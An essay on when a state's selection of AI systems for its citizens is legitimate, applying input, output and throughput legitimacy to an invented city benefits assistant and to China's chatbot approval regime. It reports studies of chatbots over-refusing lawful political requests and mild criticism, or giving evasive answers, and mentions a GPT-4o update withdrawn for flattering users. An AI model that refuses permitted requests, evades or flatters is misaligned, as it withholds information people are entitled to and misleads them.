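# What makes a state's choice of AI systems for its citizens legitimate

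## How states choose AI systems, and what legitimacy asks of them

Governments have long chosen technical products on other people's behalf. They license medicines, standardise electrical plugs, approve school textbooks and buy the computers used to calculate taxes. In the past few years they have started choosing artificial intelligence (AI) too, above all large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply to a user. An AI model is the trained program. An AI system is the product that a company or public body builds around the model, including the chat window, standing instructions, filters and connection to a database of case files. People use the system, but much of its behaviour comes from the model.

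Selection here means any act by which a state decides which AI systems people use. A law that keeps every chatbot off the market until a regulator has cleared it is a selection, and so is a purchase order for two hundred licences. In both cases public officials decide, and other people live with the result and usually pay for it. Political theorists call such a decision legitimate when the officials had the right to make it. Most of their writing on legitimacy concerns parliaments, courts and the European Union, but it applies fairly well to AI, though some parts fit less well than others.

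### Six forms of selection

A state can require an AI system, exclude it, certify it, buy it, provide it or fund it. Funding is the easiest of these to document. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision guide for governments, lists states that have paid for models of their own: Singapore (SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages), Switzerland (Apertus) and the United Arab Emirates (Falcon). Governments that buy AI systems disclose their deals less often, according to the guide. This affects legitimacy because people can't contest a contract they don't know about.

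The table orders the six forms by how much choice they leave the citizen, starting with the least.

| What the state does | Example | What the citizen can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Require | A benefits agency accepts claims only through its own AI assistant | Nothing, short of giving up the benefit |
| Exclude | A regulator bars a foreign chatbot, such as China's DeepSeek, from the country's app stores | Any other product |
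| Certify | European Union law makes the makers of high-risk systems, hiring software for instance, show that a product meets set standards | Any product that has passed |
| Buy | A city licenses a model for its benefits office | Anything, outside that office |
| Provide | A ministry gives every pupil a free account with one company's assistant | Anything, though one product comes free and ready to use |
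| Fund | Singapore pays for the SEA-LION models | Anything, with one more product on offer |

The order is rough because the forms overlap. A free assistant becomes required when a teacher sets homework that uses it. A ban that covers only officials' phones does not restrict private citizens. Approval before release, which requires an authority to clear a model before it reaches the public, falls between exclusion and certification. It works like certification, except that a maker without approval faces a total ban.

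The table also assumes that the citizen uses the tool, so its ranking fails when, as often happens, an official uses the tool on the citizen. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recounts how the UK government used an algorithm during the COVID-19 pandemic to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled. The students had not chosen the algorithm and could not switch to another. A public outcry led the government to return to teachers' assessments. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) gives the example of a risk score that feeds parole decisions and that nobody can explain to the prisoner. The state only bought these tools or had them built, which the table presents as mild, but the student and the prisoner had no choice. So from the start it matters both which form a selection takes and whether the citizen uses the tool or has it used on them.

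### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others should respect. Philosophers disagree about what follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sorts them into two broad camps. One, whose best-known member is John Rawls, thinks legitimacy explains when a state may rightly force people to do things. The other, which includes Joseph Raz, thinks it explains when a state's commands give people a reason to act, so that an order from a legitimate authority replaces some of their own reasons. Some writers add that a state may have the right to command without citizens having any duty to obey. This disagreement matters less for AI selection, because buying a system doesn't command citizens to do anything. Respecting the decision means paying the taxes that fund it, working within it, and opposing it through votes and courts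 instead of sabotage.

The right to choose AI systems belongs to people and institutions. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that an AI system's legitimacy derives wholly from the humans who design and deploy it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) is much more optimistic about putting AI into public offices, but it also holds that everything depends on human design decisions, and it names procurement first among them. A model that is clever or fair may therefore still have been chosen by people who had no right to choose it.

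Legality is the first of three concepts that are easily confused with legitimacy. A minister who uses lawful emergency powers to give a friend's company a contract without competition has broken no statute, but those who lose out have little reason to respect the decision. Legality and legitimacy do overlap. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes how German constitutional law requires any interference with freedom or property to rest on a statute, and the official who carries it out to be appointed through a chain that leads back to parliament. Private bodies may exercise public power only with a special justification, such as superior expertise. A company whose model drafts benefit decisions comes close to that exception, which is one reason lawyers worry about it.

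Legitimacy also differs from popularity. In *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2013) argues that people need no persuading to go along with a policy that matches their interests. Legitimacy matters because it leads people to accept decisions they dislike. So the popularity of a chatbot ban is little evidence that the government has the right to impose it, and an unpopular ban may be legitimate.

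A state's choice of AI system can be good policy without being legitimate, just as a man who installs the best assistant on the market on his neighbour's phone has chosen well but had no right to choose. A. John Simmons (1999) makes this distinction for whole states in *Justification and Legitimacy*. To justify a state is to show that having one of that kind is morally acceptable and better than having none. To show that a particular state is legitimate, one has to look at its actual dealings with the people it governs, which for Simmons means their consent. Simmons admits that this is a minority view and that most contemporary philosophers think the two need the same arguments. His consent standard is also very hard to meet. Hardly anyone ever agreed to be governed, an objection that goes back to David Hume, and almost no public contract would meet it. But one can keep the distinction without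 requiring consent. A model's top score in testing is a reason to choose it, but it doesn't determine who gets to choose or how.

The discussion so far concerns normative legitimacy, which is a decision-maker's right to decide. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the decision-maker has that right. The sociologist Max Weber based his account of political order on such beliefs, which he traced to tradition, a leader's charisma and faith in legal rules. Social scientists can measure these beliefs, but doing so is harder than running a simple poll. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, warns that what people say in surveys is only loosely related to what they do, and prefers to look at conduct such as falling turnout or rising tax evasion. Engel adds that the public may not know whether it is governed well or badly. An advertising campaign can raise perceived legitimacy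 without changing whether a government has the right to decide. Perceived legitimacy still matters a great deal in practice, because a government that has it needs fewer inspectors and fines.

Scharpf argues in his 2013 chapter that the need for justification grows with the size of the sacrifice and with how much people care about the issue. By this standard, the six forms need different amounts of justification. A government that funds one more model takes a little tax money and forbids nothing, so a vote on the budget may be enough. A government that requires people to use a single assistant, or uses AI to score prisoners, needs much more justification.

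### The tests of input, output and throughput

Scharpf drew the best-known distinction between sources of legitimacy, input and output, in 1970 and developed it in a 1999 book on European government. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) explains it through Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people". Government by the people has input legitimacy, which requires that binding decisions come from the authentic preferences of those they bind. People then comply because, in a sense, they made the rule. Government for the people has output legitimacy, which requires that decisions serve the common interest. People then comply because government solves problems they could not solve alone.

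The **input** test concerns who had a say before the state decided. Did voters, or representatives they can remove, make the choice or at least approve it? Could the people who will use the system or be affected by it state a view that could have changed the result? Elections are the usual way to give people a say, but they cover a specific AI contract only very indirectly, since hardly anyone bases their vote on one.

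Scharpf recognizes that "the people" are many groups whose interests conflict. If decisions require consensus, any group can block any solution. Under majority rule, a minority that keeps losing has reason to accept the result only if the majority gives some weight to its welfare. This matters for AI in public services because the people on whom officials use it most (claimants, migrants, prisoners) are usually a small part of the electorate, and some of them cannot vote at all. Scharpf also notes that one country's choices affect people in others, as when interest rates set by Germany's central bank affected French workers. Similarly, a state that depends on a foreign supplier's model is subject to decisions its own voters had no say in. This is the core of the case for digital sovereignty, a state's ability to control the digital technology its people rely on.

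Output legitimacy depends on whether the selection serves the people it governs. Scharpf's test is slightly stricter than whether the system works, because it justifies public power for problems that people cannot solve individually, through the market or by voluntary cooperation. Since anyone with a phone can already choose a chatbot, a government that chooses one for them has to name a problem that their own choices leave unsolved. For example, a market that rewards size will serve speakers of small languages badly, and the SEA-LION models are a plausible answer to that. The problem is less obvious when a ministry gives pupils a product that many of them already use.

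People also disagree fundamentally about what counts as a good result, and accuracy benchmarks can't settle that disagreement. Scharpf's 2013 chapter distinguishes two traditions. Republican thinkers believe a political community has a common good, which its citizens work out together through public debate. Market liberals doubt that a common good exists beyond individuals' interests, and would let government act only where markets fail. Building a national AI model to express a country's culture looks like a good public purpose to republican thinkers and a subsidy to market liberals.

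**Throughput.** Systems theorists call the process between citizens' input and the results the black box. Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, argued that theorists had neglected this process. Her working paper *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), which preceded her 2013 article on the subject, called its quality throughput legitimacy. To Lincoln's government of, by and for the people, it added governing *with* the people, through consultation of organised interests. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) lists four standards for the process, which are accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness, and treats legality and fairness as underlying them. It sets aside a fifth, efficacy, meaning competent and efficient handling, as mainly technical.

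The throughput criteria have specific meanings. Accountability, for example, requires that an official give information about what was done, that others be able to discuss it, and that the official can face sanctions for misconduct. A press release meets only the first requirement. Fairness means applying the rules equally and visibly. Lawyers add that the state should give reasons and allow its decisions to be reviewed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that accuracy is necessary but insufficient for AI inside public agencies, because a public body's claim to govern also rests on lawful authority, reasoned decisions, participation and the chance to have a decision looked at again. Applying the throughput test therefore means checking whether the state published its criteria, gave its reasons, treated competing suppliers alike, and left people a way to appeal.

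The standards can work against each other. If a city publishes every question it will use to test the models in a tender, the process is transparent, but suppliers can train on the questions and the test then measures nothing. A bad process can also undermine whatever else was done well. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, gives the example of the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's real achievements, including the groundwork for enlarging the Union. Theorists disagree about whether good results can, conversely, make up for citizens having no say.

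The tests sometimes overlap. Schmidt concedes that an interest group pressing its case might count as input, as throughput, or even as output if its advice becomes policy. For AI selections, a workable rule is to count a consultation as input when people's answers could change what the state picks, and as throughput when it is a step that officials owe to everyone regardless. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) instead separates the legitimacy of outcome, procedure and structure. Structure concerns who sets a system's objectives and who has a voice while developers build it. The paper's example is software that recommends job applicants at equal rates for every group. The outcome looks fair, but that alone does not make the system legitimate, because applicants cannot correct an error and disabled people had no part in the design. The paper also argues that a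 transparent and friendly process does not make a tool legitimate if the tool keeps harming one group.

### Basic rights as a limit

Most liberal theories leave room for a veto even when a government passes all three tests: citizens debated the choice and voted for it, officials followed a clean process, and the system works. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled for schoolchildren who had refused to salute the flag, and wrote that free speech, worship and other fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote; they depend on the ..." (reprinted by the National Constitution Center). Rawls reached a similar conclusion. His liberal principle holds that political power is legitimate only when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable people, could endorse, and nobody could be expected to endorse a constitution that let others strip them of their freedoms.

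One argument is that elections cannot legitimately override rights, even if elections are the source of legitimacy, because rights and elections have the same basis. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten, 2011) discusses Thomas Christiano's version, in which the ideal of treating people publicly as equals justifies both the democratic process and freedom of conscience, of private pursuits and of association. On this view, a majority that votes away a minority's freedom of conscience destroys the basis of its own authority. Republicans, in Scharpf's account, instead want the political process to decide how far rights reach once the freedoms needed for taking part in politics are safe. Rosebury, in *The Moral Weight of a Democratic Majority*, reminds liberals that people do not lose equal standing by being in the majority, so numbers carry some moral weight even where they do not decide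 the outcome.

Scharpf treats rights and independent courts as the negative half of output legitimacy, the things a government for the people must not do. But if a rights violation is one bad result among others, enough good results might outweigh it, which is the standard objection to judging governments by total happiness. Treating rights as a separate limit on all three tests avoids this problem. The limit need not be absolute. Most constitutions let a state restrict speech or privacy for a strong reason and by proportionate means, but the size of the majority does not count as such a reason.

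The rights at stake vary with the form of selection. Excluding a chatbot affects free expression because it cuts people off from a source of information and a means of writing. Requiring people to use one affects their privacy, since they have to hand over what they type. When officials use AI tools on citizens, the first concern is discrimination, followed by whether people can learn why a decision went against them. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* also lists human autonomy and dignity, which are harder to defend in court.

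### How choosing a model differs from choosing office software

States buy spreadsheets and email programs all the time, and nobody writes political theory about it. Three things make a language model different.

Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model will answer moral questions, such as those about euthanasia, and the answers vary from one model to another. Engel and colleagues gave four models versions of the trolley problem, in which one can save five people by sacrificing one. When saving the five meant pulling a lever, all four models chose the sacrifice more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing a man off a bridge, or taking from one patient to save five others, Claude was very hesitant while the other three were quite willing. The researchers then told the models to reason by a stated moral theory. Gemini followed the instructions well, Mistral somewhat, and Llama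 hardly at all, while Claude was difficult to persuade that a decision could rest on utilitarian grounds. Engel concludes that lawmakers should not expect neutrality from a model that helps them draft rules. Trolley problems are very different from housing benefit decisions, but the experiment shows that a state may not be able to remove a model's moral stance by instructing it.

The country where a model is made is a poor guide to its political positions. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses United Nations voting data to place models in world politics, finds that a domestic firm's model need not share its government's positions, while a foreign one may be close to them on one issue and far from them on another. It also warns that a model's default judgements affect which options look moderate. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*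 (2026) tested models on politics in Switzerland's national languages. The language barely mattered for GPT-5.4 and Claude, but it changed the politics of Mistral and Llama in practice, so two citizens of one country could ask the same question and get different answers. The paper also found that models from five countries converge on one abstract political position. If the models lean alike, a state that picks one of them causes less distortion than critics fear, but citizens' freedom to choose their own model also protects them less than its defenders hope.

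The second difference is that the product changes after the state has chosen it. A supplier can retrain the model, replace it with a newer one or rewrite its standing instructions overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days because the new version flattered users. Office software gets updates too, but an update to a spreadsheet does not change the advice a worried person receives. A vote, a certificate or a tender applies to the version that somebody tested, and it is unclear how much of that approval carries over to a later version.

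Third, one choice affects a very large number of conversations. If a ministry gives an assistant to 500,000 pupils and each asks ten questions a week, five million answers a week come from a single source. Teachers have slants too, but there are thousands of teachers and their slants partly cancel out, while a single model's slants do not.

Textbooks are probably the closest precedent for a state's choice of AI systems. States already choose them, they also reach everyone and take sides, and people do fight over them. But a committee or an angry parent can read a whole textbook before a school adopts it, while no one can read in advance everything a model will say. As Engel points out, about the only way to learn how a frontier model behaves is to run experiments on it, and that makes choosing the test questions a political act itself.

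### A city picks an assistant

Imagine a city whose benefits office serves 60,000 claimants, 18,000 of whom deal with it in a language other than English. The council votes a sum for "digital services". The IT department invites three suppliers to bid, tests their products on 500 questions in English, and buys the cheapest one that gets at least 90 per cent right. The assistant answers claimants' questions on the city's website and also writes a summary of each file for the caseworker. So citizens use one half of the system themselves, and officials use the other half on them. (Everything in this example, figures included, is made up.)

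The city's choice has some input legitimacy, though not much. Elected councillors approved the money, and voters can remove them. But no councillor knew that "digital services" meant a language model, and no one asked the claimants. Claimants are a minority and most residents will never use the assistant, so majority rule gives claimants little protection. A panel of forty claimants, convened before the tender with the power to change its criteria, would have helped, and would have cost very little compared with the contract.

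The process has some merits, since it had three bidders, one test and a published price, and the city can explain its choice. But while a claimant whom a caseworker turns down gets a letter and can challenge the decision, a claimant whom the assistant wrongly tells that she does not qualify never applies, so there is no decision to appeal. Claimants also cannot see the file summaries, so a claimant cannot point out that hers left out her second child. In the fourth month the supplier replaces the model, as the contract allows, so the 500 test answers are from a product the city no longer has.

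Replies that took nine days now take seconds. Most users surveyed are satisfied, but this is evidence of little beyond perceived legitimacy, since people who get a confident wrong answer tend to be satisfied too. The assistant is right 94 per cent of the time in English and 81 per cent of the time in the other languages. If each claimant asks one question, the city's average is about 90 per cent, which meets its own standard. However, the 42,000 English speakers receive 2,520 wrong answers and the 18,000 others receive 3,420, so 30 per cent of claimants receive 58 per cent of the errors. The assistant therefore performs well for the city as a whole but poorly for claimants who use other languages.

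An assistant's tone also involves a political choice. An assistant that greets an uncertain claimant with "you may well be entitled, here is the form" and one that opens with the penalties for false claims can be equally accurate, but they will produce different numbers of applications. Here the supplier's defaults settled how strongly to encourage claims, an issue the council has probably debated at every budget for twenty years.

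Suppose the city fixes all these problems by holding a proper vote, consulting claimants, adding a right to a human reply, retesting after each update, and getting every language above 94 per cent. If a caseworker then notices that the summaries flag files for fraud checks partly by nationality, a unanimous council and a perfect tender would not make that acceptable, because a majority has no right to trade away equal treatment. A different problem arises if the assistant works so well that the city closes its counter and phone line. The city has not chosen a new model, but it has moved from buying the assistant to requiring claimants to use it. The budget line gave the city weak authority to buy the assistant and gives it none to require its use.

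The same questions fit a city's tender and a national ban:

- What exactly did the state do, what can citizens still choose, and do they use the system or do officials use it on them?
- Who had a say, and did it include the people most affected?
- Did the state publish its criteria and reasons, treat suppliers and citizens alike, and leave a way to appeal?
- What problem did the choice solve that people could not solve for themselves, and for whom did it work badly?
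- Does it breach a basic right that no vote can remove?
- Who checks again when the model changes?
- Do the people affected believe that the decision-maker had the right to decide, and how good is the evidence for that?

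## China's approval of chatbots before public release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to get state approval for chatbots before offering them to the public. Citizens can choose only among the products that officials approve. They cannot vote those officials out, so the system has little input legitimacy, and the case for it rests almost entirely on output legitimacy. China therefore shows how far good results can support a government's claim to legitimacy, and what people must be able to find out for that claim to mean much.

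### From trained model to public chatbot

The basic rules for launching a chatbot in China are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven government bodies issued them, with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), listed first. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company that trained its own language model could use it in its own offices without filing anything under these rules.

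For a public launch, Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase, but it almost certainly covers a chatbot that will discuss anything with anyone. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of public virtues, and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans discrimination, invasion of privacy and theft of trade secrets, which most governments would also want to prevent.

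The company then makes two filings, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the generative service with its provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). It must complete them before launch, and Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the requirement as government approval, although "filing" sounds like sending in a form and Article 23 treats administrative permits as a separate matter. The Measures set no deadline for the regulator and no procedure for a rejected company to contest the decision. Even if general administrative law offers some remedy, this is a weak point in throughput legitimacy.

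The tests are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but regulators use it to support the filing process. The first requirements cover training data. The company must sample each source and drop any in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on), and 96 per cent must be clean.

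The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of core socialist values. They include subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, "false and harmful information" and harm to the national image.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property.
- Seven are harms to other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
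- Two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

The company tests the model against these risks with three banks of questions, which it must refresh at least once a month.

| What the test measures | Smallest allowed bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human graders, 1,000 for software | At least 90% clean in each check |
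| Whether the model refuses what it must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model can give 100 risky answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The test questions target the risks, so the model should give risky answers far less often in ordinary conversations. The largest question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the groups on core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other risks.

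The must-answer bank has to include at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't get a model approved by having it stay silent about politics. The model has to answer questions about the Chinese system without harming the national image.

Companies that have to meet the standard helped to write it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The other drafters include universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no organisation representing users. Industry helps to write technical standards in most countries, but this one also defines which political answers count as safe.

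Providers run the security assessment themselves, but the state checks their work. The Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Pan and Xu, describes specialised CAC teams auditing models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. Once the service is public, the company must show the model's name and filing number, take complaints, and suspend users who repeatedly type illegal content. It must also repeat its in-house safety assessment after every important update, which the invented city in the previous section did not require in its contract. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

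### Filed, unfiled and foreign services

The register grew from 64 services at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later, according to the regulator's count reported in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which call a filed model instead of running their own, had completed a lighter registration with local offices. The notice does not report how many services the regulator turned away.

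Unfiled services risk removal. Under Article 21 of the Measures, regulators can also issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI abuses, with failure to file first on its list. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) carries the regulator's report that officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in the first phase. The report doesn't break this figure down, so some of them may have had a filing but broken another rule. Huawei's app store now checks for filings, so a private company helps enforce the requirement.

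Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking. China began to block ChatGPT in February 2023, six months before the Measures took effect.

A foreign company gets into the Chinese market by using a Chinese model. Tate (2026) reported in July, in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, that Apple would work with Baidu and Alibaba. Tate (2026) reported in October, in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, that Alibaba's models had been cleared, nearly two years after Apple Intelligence launched elsewhere. Mainland users still did not have Apple Intelligence.

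The regime also expanded in 2026. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that separate rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July. In the same month, the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on the phone itself, and the state planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

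Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

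Wrong answers were a smaller problem, though DeepSeek got about 22 per cent completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, answered that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

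Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that regulation causes Chinese models to refuse more often. Censorship of the Chinese internet text the models learned from might also explain the difference, but asking the same questions in English changed each model's refusal rate by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. Most of that gap disappeared on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weak engineering can't be the whole explanation. Of the Chinese models tested, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one that predated the Measures, but it came out of a university, which may explain its openness equally well.

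Only one of the Chinese models they tested dates from 2025. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested newer ones, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China.

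The evidence from comparing countries is much weaker. The gap between the refusal rates of Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but the comparison covered only eight models. Randomly shuffling the country labels produces a difference that large 24 per cent of the time. A model's origin alone is therefore less informative than its different treatment of two otherwise identical requests.

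The models refused requests for help organising people more often than requests to criticise the government, even when the rally was peaceful and supported the government. This matches what political scientists have found about censorship of Chinese social media, where censors often leave harsh criticism up and remove posts that could bring people onto the street. But the models also refused some requests for mild criticism that involved no organising, although they could tell criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests. When the researchers switched to Chinese, the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing outright, and users are less likely to notice evasion.

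Neither study tests exactly what a Chinese user sees. Pan and Xu queried the models through programming interfaces, and when they tried the consumer apps by hand, they found that some shut down a conversation and erased it. Their figures may therefore understate the filtering in a filed product. However, a refusal can have causes other than filtering. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about foreign ones, but it also counted some replies as refusals when the model didn't recognise the name.

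American models have a milder version of the problem. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for political criticism of various governments. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that, taken together, the models were much more likely to criticise authorities in countries such as Japan and the United States than in countries that punish criticism, including China. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in *Fortune*, describes a *Nature* study that found Chinese state media in AI training data and found that it affects what models say about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave friendlier answers about Beijing in Chinese than in English.

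### The argument from performance

Chinese officials seldom set out a theory of legitimacy, but their statements support an argument that runs as follows:

1. Approval before release makes chatbots safer and helps the industry to grow.
2. Citizens benefit from both, and could not have secured either by choosing chatbots for themselves.
3. A state that secures such benefits has the right to use the means that produce them.
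4. So the Chinese state has the right to decide which chatbots the public may use.

Officials can point to rules that support the industry's growth and to many signs of that growth. Article 3 of the Measures commits the state to give development and security equal weight, and the exemption for unreleased models keeps the regulator out of laboratory research. Cui reports the CAC's view that some Chinese services now lead the world. Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) lists the filings among the breakthroughs of the past five years. ECNS's *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (2026) reports that China has more than 6,000 AI companies and that official statisticians expected the core industry to pass 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion).

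These figures are good evidence that approval has not stopped the industry from growing, but they do little to show that approval helped it, because there is no similar Chinese market without approval to compare. The number of filings is a particularly weak measure of success, since it rises whenever another company has to file. Approval has also had drawbacks, such as the long wait for Apple's assistant.

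The safety claim is stronger in principle. Zou and Zhang, two scholars at universities in Sydney and Beijing, describe the Measures as a response to the risks of public-facing AI, above all the safety and security of information content. No individual user can inspect a chatbot's training data or test it for discrimination, so this is the kind of problem that Scharpf thinks justifies public power. But there is no measure of harm. The 14,000 products in the 2026 campaign are a count of enforcement, which is about as consistent with a regime that works well as with one that thousands of developers ignore. The standard's pass rate doesn't measure harm either, because it combines failures that hurt users with failures that embarrass the government.

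*China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that 602 million people were using generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7 per cent in a year. People rarely keep using something useless, so the technology presumably does them some good. But we can infer little from this about whether the approval requirement benefits them, because they were choosing from a list that leaves out ChatGPT, and nobody knows how many would have preferred it.

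Polls in China regularly find very high support for the government, but people who fear the consequences may hide their views. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this with list experiments, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, which hides their answer to the sensitive one. Support for the Communist Party was above 90 per cent when the researchers asked directly and between 50 and 70 per cent when they used lists. That is still a majority, so fear does not explain all of the support. But people can support the Party without supporting its approval of chatbots, and neither figure shows that the state has the right to decide.

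Even someone who accepts that benefiting citizens gives a state the right to screen chatbots can object that this right covers only the rules that produce the benefits. Tests for privacy and discrimination plausibly protect users, but a ban on harming the national image doesn't make a chatbot safer for a child. The official answer would be that social stability is also a benefit, one that no citizen can secure alone. That is a serious argument, since disorder can be terrible for ordinary people. But defenders of this kind of filtering would still have to show that it produces enough stability to justify what people lose by it.

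### When the state filters the evidence

The argument from performance rests on facts about the government's record, so its strength depends on whether people can check them. A government that filters what chatbots say about its record removes part of the evidence for its claim. This is true even when the filter hides no failure, if the chatbot would give much the same answer whether the government had succeeded or failed.

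An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a flood relief scheme is equally likely to have worked or failed, and a user asks an assistant about it. An unfiltered assistant reports success in 90 of 100 cases where the scheme worked and in 20 of 100 where it failed. If it reports success, the user can be about 82 per cent confident that the scheme worked. A filtered assistant reports success in 95 of 100 cases where the scheme worked and in 90 of 100 where it failed. If this assistant reports success, she can be only about 51 per cent confident, so the report gives her almost no reason to believe the scheme worked, even if it did.

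Real models aren't as uniform as this. But Pan and Xu recorded a case of the problem, in which a user asked about internet censorship and got the state's description of its own censorship. The problem is also part of the standard's definition of safety. If an assistant correctly tells a user that relief money never arrived, a grader could mark the answer as a harm to the national image.

People can largely judge their government without a chatbot on things they experience for themselves. They know whether the trains run, whether wages have risen and whether the local hospital is any good, and this probably explains much of the Party's real support. They are less able to judge what happens in other provinces or to minorities, or what would have happened under a different policy. They can hardly judge approval itself, since they can't see the answers that the filter removed. As Liu and colleagues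 point out, researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who gets a refusal sees it. Pan and Xu add that people who know little about politics and ask a chatbot for background lose the most.

Political scientists who study authoritarian states argue that rulers have reason to tolerate complaints about corrupt officials, which show where policy is failing, while stopping people from organising. On this view, China's system keeps the most important evidence and uses it to govern better. But that evidence reaches the rulers, whereas the argument from performance is supposed to give citizens a reason to accept their rulers' decisions. Chatbots also seem to be worse than human censors at separating tolerated complaints from forbidden speech. A developer risks much more punishment for a forbidden answer than for an unnecessary refusal, so it has reason to make its chatbot refuse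 too much. This is consistent with the refusals of mild criticism that Liu and colleagues found.

The must-answer test could correct for this, as it caps refusals at 5 per cent. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of Pan and Xu's questions, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the cap, because companies build their own question banks and can leave out awkward questions. Pan and Xu's results on the less sensitive questions suggest that a model can answer freely on permitted subjects and still refuse questions on subjects that would count as evidence against the government.

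A defender can also cite findings that GPT-4o and Claude also lean towards Beijing when they answer in Chinese, and argue that unblocking them would not give Chinese users a neutral source. This does weaken any simple contrast between free and censored models. But part of the lean comes from Chinese state media in the training data, so the state's own control of information helped to cause it. In Pan and Xu's tests, the American models still answered nearly every question, and a user who can compare several models is better placed than one who can't.

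The hardest reply to answer is that if legitimacy depends on results, it depends on the results themselves, which exist whether or not anyone may discuss them. A doctor who cures a patient has cured him even if she burns the records. So the objection shows only that outsiders can't tell whether the Chinese state is legitimate, and it may still be legitimate. I think this reply is correct, but it greatly weakens the defender's case. The argument was supposed to give citizens a reason to respect decisions they had no say in, and a citizen can't act on a reason that the state prevents her from checking.

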